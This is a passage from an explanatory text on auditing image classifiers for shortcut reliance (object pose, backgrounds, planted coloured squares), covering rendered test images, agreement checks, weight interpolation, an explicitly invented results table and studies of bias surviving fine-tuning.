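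| Control trained on varied renders | Accuracy on upturned objects recovers | The pictures contain enough information to name the objects | The control may use features peculiar to these renders |

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a similar control. After full fine-tuning on ordinary renders, the models averaged 32.7% accuracy on new objects in varied poses. When 95% of the training objects varied in pose, the average rose to 68.7%, which recovered 36 of the 50 points lost. Some of the other 14 points may come from views that hide what the object is. The control also lowered accuracy at the ordinary pose, to about 73% from 83%. The 73% is rough because, judging from the scores, each model appears to have had only 54 ordinary test pictures in these runs, which gives a standard error of about 6 points.

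Reliance on pose is the best explanation if the gap appears in the unchanged model, persists across random draws and after both adaptations, and the control recovers. The main alternative is that rendering does damage only at unusual poses, which photographs of upturned objects could rule out. If the control also fails, the problem may lie in the images themselves.

If the gap shrinks sharply after adaptation, either rendering shift caused the gap or the adaptation removed a cue, as in the coffee mug example. We can't tell which from the renders alone.

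A gap can also grow after adaptation, as CLIP's did. Without adaptation, varying the pose lowered CLIP's accuracy by 14.1 points, to 53% of its original value. With a new final layer, CLIP lost 42.4 points and kept 41% of its accuracy, and the fall in log-odds grew from 0.82 to 1.81. Ibrahim and colleagues call the gaps comparable, but the gap after adaptation is larger on all three measures. Part of the difference may come from category names that CLIP matched badly. If CLIP never matches a name correctly, it gets that object wrong in every pose, which shrinks the gap in points but does not change the share of accuracy kept. The adaptation therefore probably did increase CLIP's dependence on pose.

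### Checking whether adaptation changed the network

The simplest check is to run the original and the adapted network on the same photographs and count how often they give the same label. The tester needs a baseline for this number, because two networks that are each 80% accurate must agree on at least 60% of pictures, however differently they work. One baseline is how often two copies of the network agree when adapted in the same way from different random starting weights.

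High agreement on ordinary photographs doesn't show that two networks use the same cues. If every boat is on water, a network that relies on water and a network that relies on hulls will classify boats the same way. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) therefore compares networks by their invariances. A network is invariant to a change, such as a swapped background, if the change doesn't increase its loss. Two networks are "mechanistically similar" if they are invariant to the same set of changes.

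To test this, the team put a small box into each picture of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, at a position that depended on the class. They then compared networks on pictures with the box, without it, with it in a random position, and with it in its usual position over a random photograph. A network that uses only the box does well on the pictures with random photographs and badly on those without the box, while a network that uses the object does the reverse.

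An auditor can run the same comparison before and after adaptation. If swapping the backgrounds of photographs lowers the original network's score by 30 points and the adapted network's by 10, adaptation has removed about two-thirds of the dependence. Testing the adapted network on renders will then probably understate how much the original network relies on backgrounds.

The checks should include some pairs of changes. Classifier B failed only when the chair was upturned and the light was dim, so it would pass a test of either change alone on ordinary pictures. Lubana and colleagues also state that testing single changes is enough, because a network invariant to each of two changes must be invariant to both together, but this reasoning fails when the tests start only from ordinary pictures.

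Another check interpolates between the network's weights before fine-tuning, θ₁, and its weights afterward, θ₂. The tester measures the loss of the networks with weights (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂ for values of t between 0 and 1. Lubana and colleagues argue that if the loss rises between the two endpoints, the original and fine-tuned networks rely on different cues. A constant loss doesn't prove that they rely on the same ones. The two networks must have identical layers, so the method suits a comparison between a network in which only the final layer is new and the same network after further fine-tuning.

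### Planting a known shortcut

These checks share a weakness, which is that nobody knows the true reliance of the network under test. A researcher can get round this by building a shortcut into a photograph-trained classifier and checking whether the audit finds it:

1. Add a cue, such as a small coloured square, to some photographs of one group of classes, and train a classifier on the collection. Train a clean twin on the unaltered photographs.
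2. On new photographs, measure how often adding the cue turns a correct answer into a wrong one, for both networks.
3. Adapt both networks to the same ordinary renders, without the cue.
4. Repeat the measurement on photographs and then on renders.

Invented results might look like this.

| Correct answers that the cue makes wrong | Original, on photographs | Adapted, on photographs | Adapted, on renders |
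|---|---|---|---|
| Planted network | 60% | 45% | 30% |
| Clean twin | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Difference in points | 55 | 40 | 20 |

The audit finds the shortcut here but reports 20 points instead of 55. The middle column shows that adaptation accounts for 15 points of the shortfall, because it weakened the network's dependence on the cue, and that the switch from photographs to renders hid the other 20. The clean twin shows how much the square disturbs a network that never learned to use it.

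No study seems to have run this experiment with renders. In the closest one, *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) adapted networks to other collections of photographs. They added a yellow square to a fraction of ImageNet's dog pictures and trained a ResNet-18, then adapted it to tasks whose training pictures never contained the square. When they trained only a new final layer, the adapted networks consistently remained more sensitive to the square than networks pretrained on clean photographs. After full fine-tuning the effect persisted but was smaller, and most of the other network designs they tried seemed more resistant to it.

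Training a single-layer classifier on new pictures does not change a weight if the feature it multiplies never appears in them. Salman and colleagues use this to explain how a planted cue can remain after adaptation.

Ordinary cues also persisted after adaptation. ImageNet-trained networks tend to predict "chain-link fence" for images with a chain-like pattern. After Salman and colleagues adapted such a network to CIFAR-10, which has no fence class, overlaying the pattern still skewed its predictions towards one class. This happened with both kinds of adaptation, but not in networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch.

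When the square was instead added to the new pictures at random, full fine-tuning removed the dependence on it, while training only the final layer did not fully remove it. For an audit, this is a reason to keep the suspected cue out of the adaptation renders instead of randomizing it, especially before full fine-tuning.

The amount of adaptation data also matters. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, pretrained a network to classify faces by gender, then fully fine-tuned it to detect other attributes. With 1,024 training pictures, this network was more biased than its controls on 4 of 11 attributes. The difference disappeared at about 512 pictures for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. Ibrahim and colleagues probably adapted their models on a number between these, about 2,400 distinct ordinary renders. The tasks differ too much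 to predict from these figures whether reliance on the factor would survive adaptation, but a planted-shortcut experiment should vary the number of renders as well as the method.

A rendered audit should also vary the planted cue. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) uses three kinds in medical images: a square in a fixed place, a square in a random place, and faint random noise over the whole image. The noise would be the hardest to use in a rendered audit because image noise is also a rendering setting, so randomizing it during adaptation would train the network to ignore the planted cue.

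To test whether an audit detects reliance on pose, a researcher needs to plant a link between pose and class in the training data. A simple way is to rotate some of the photographs of one class by 90 degrees, so that a sideways orientation predicts that class. A renderer can then rotate any object the same way. This would test only whether the audit detects a learned association with orientation. Rotated photographs would not teach the model how a chair looks from below, so failures on viewpoints missing from the training data would need a separate experiment. In that experiment, the researcher would withhold all photographs of some classes taken from one side.
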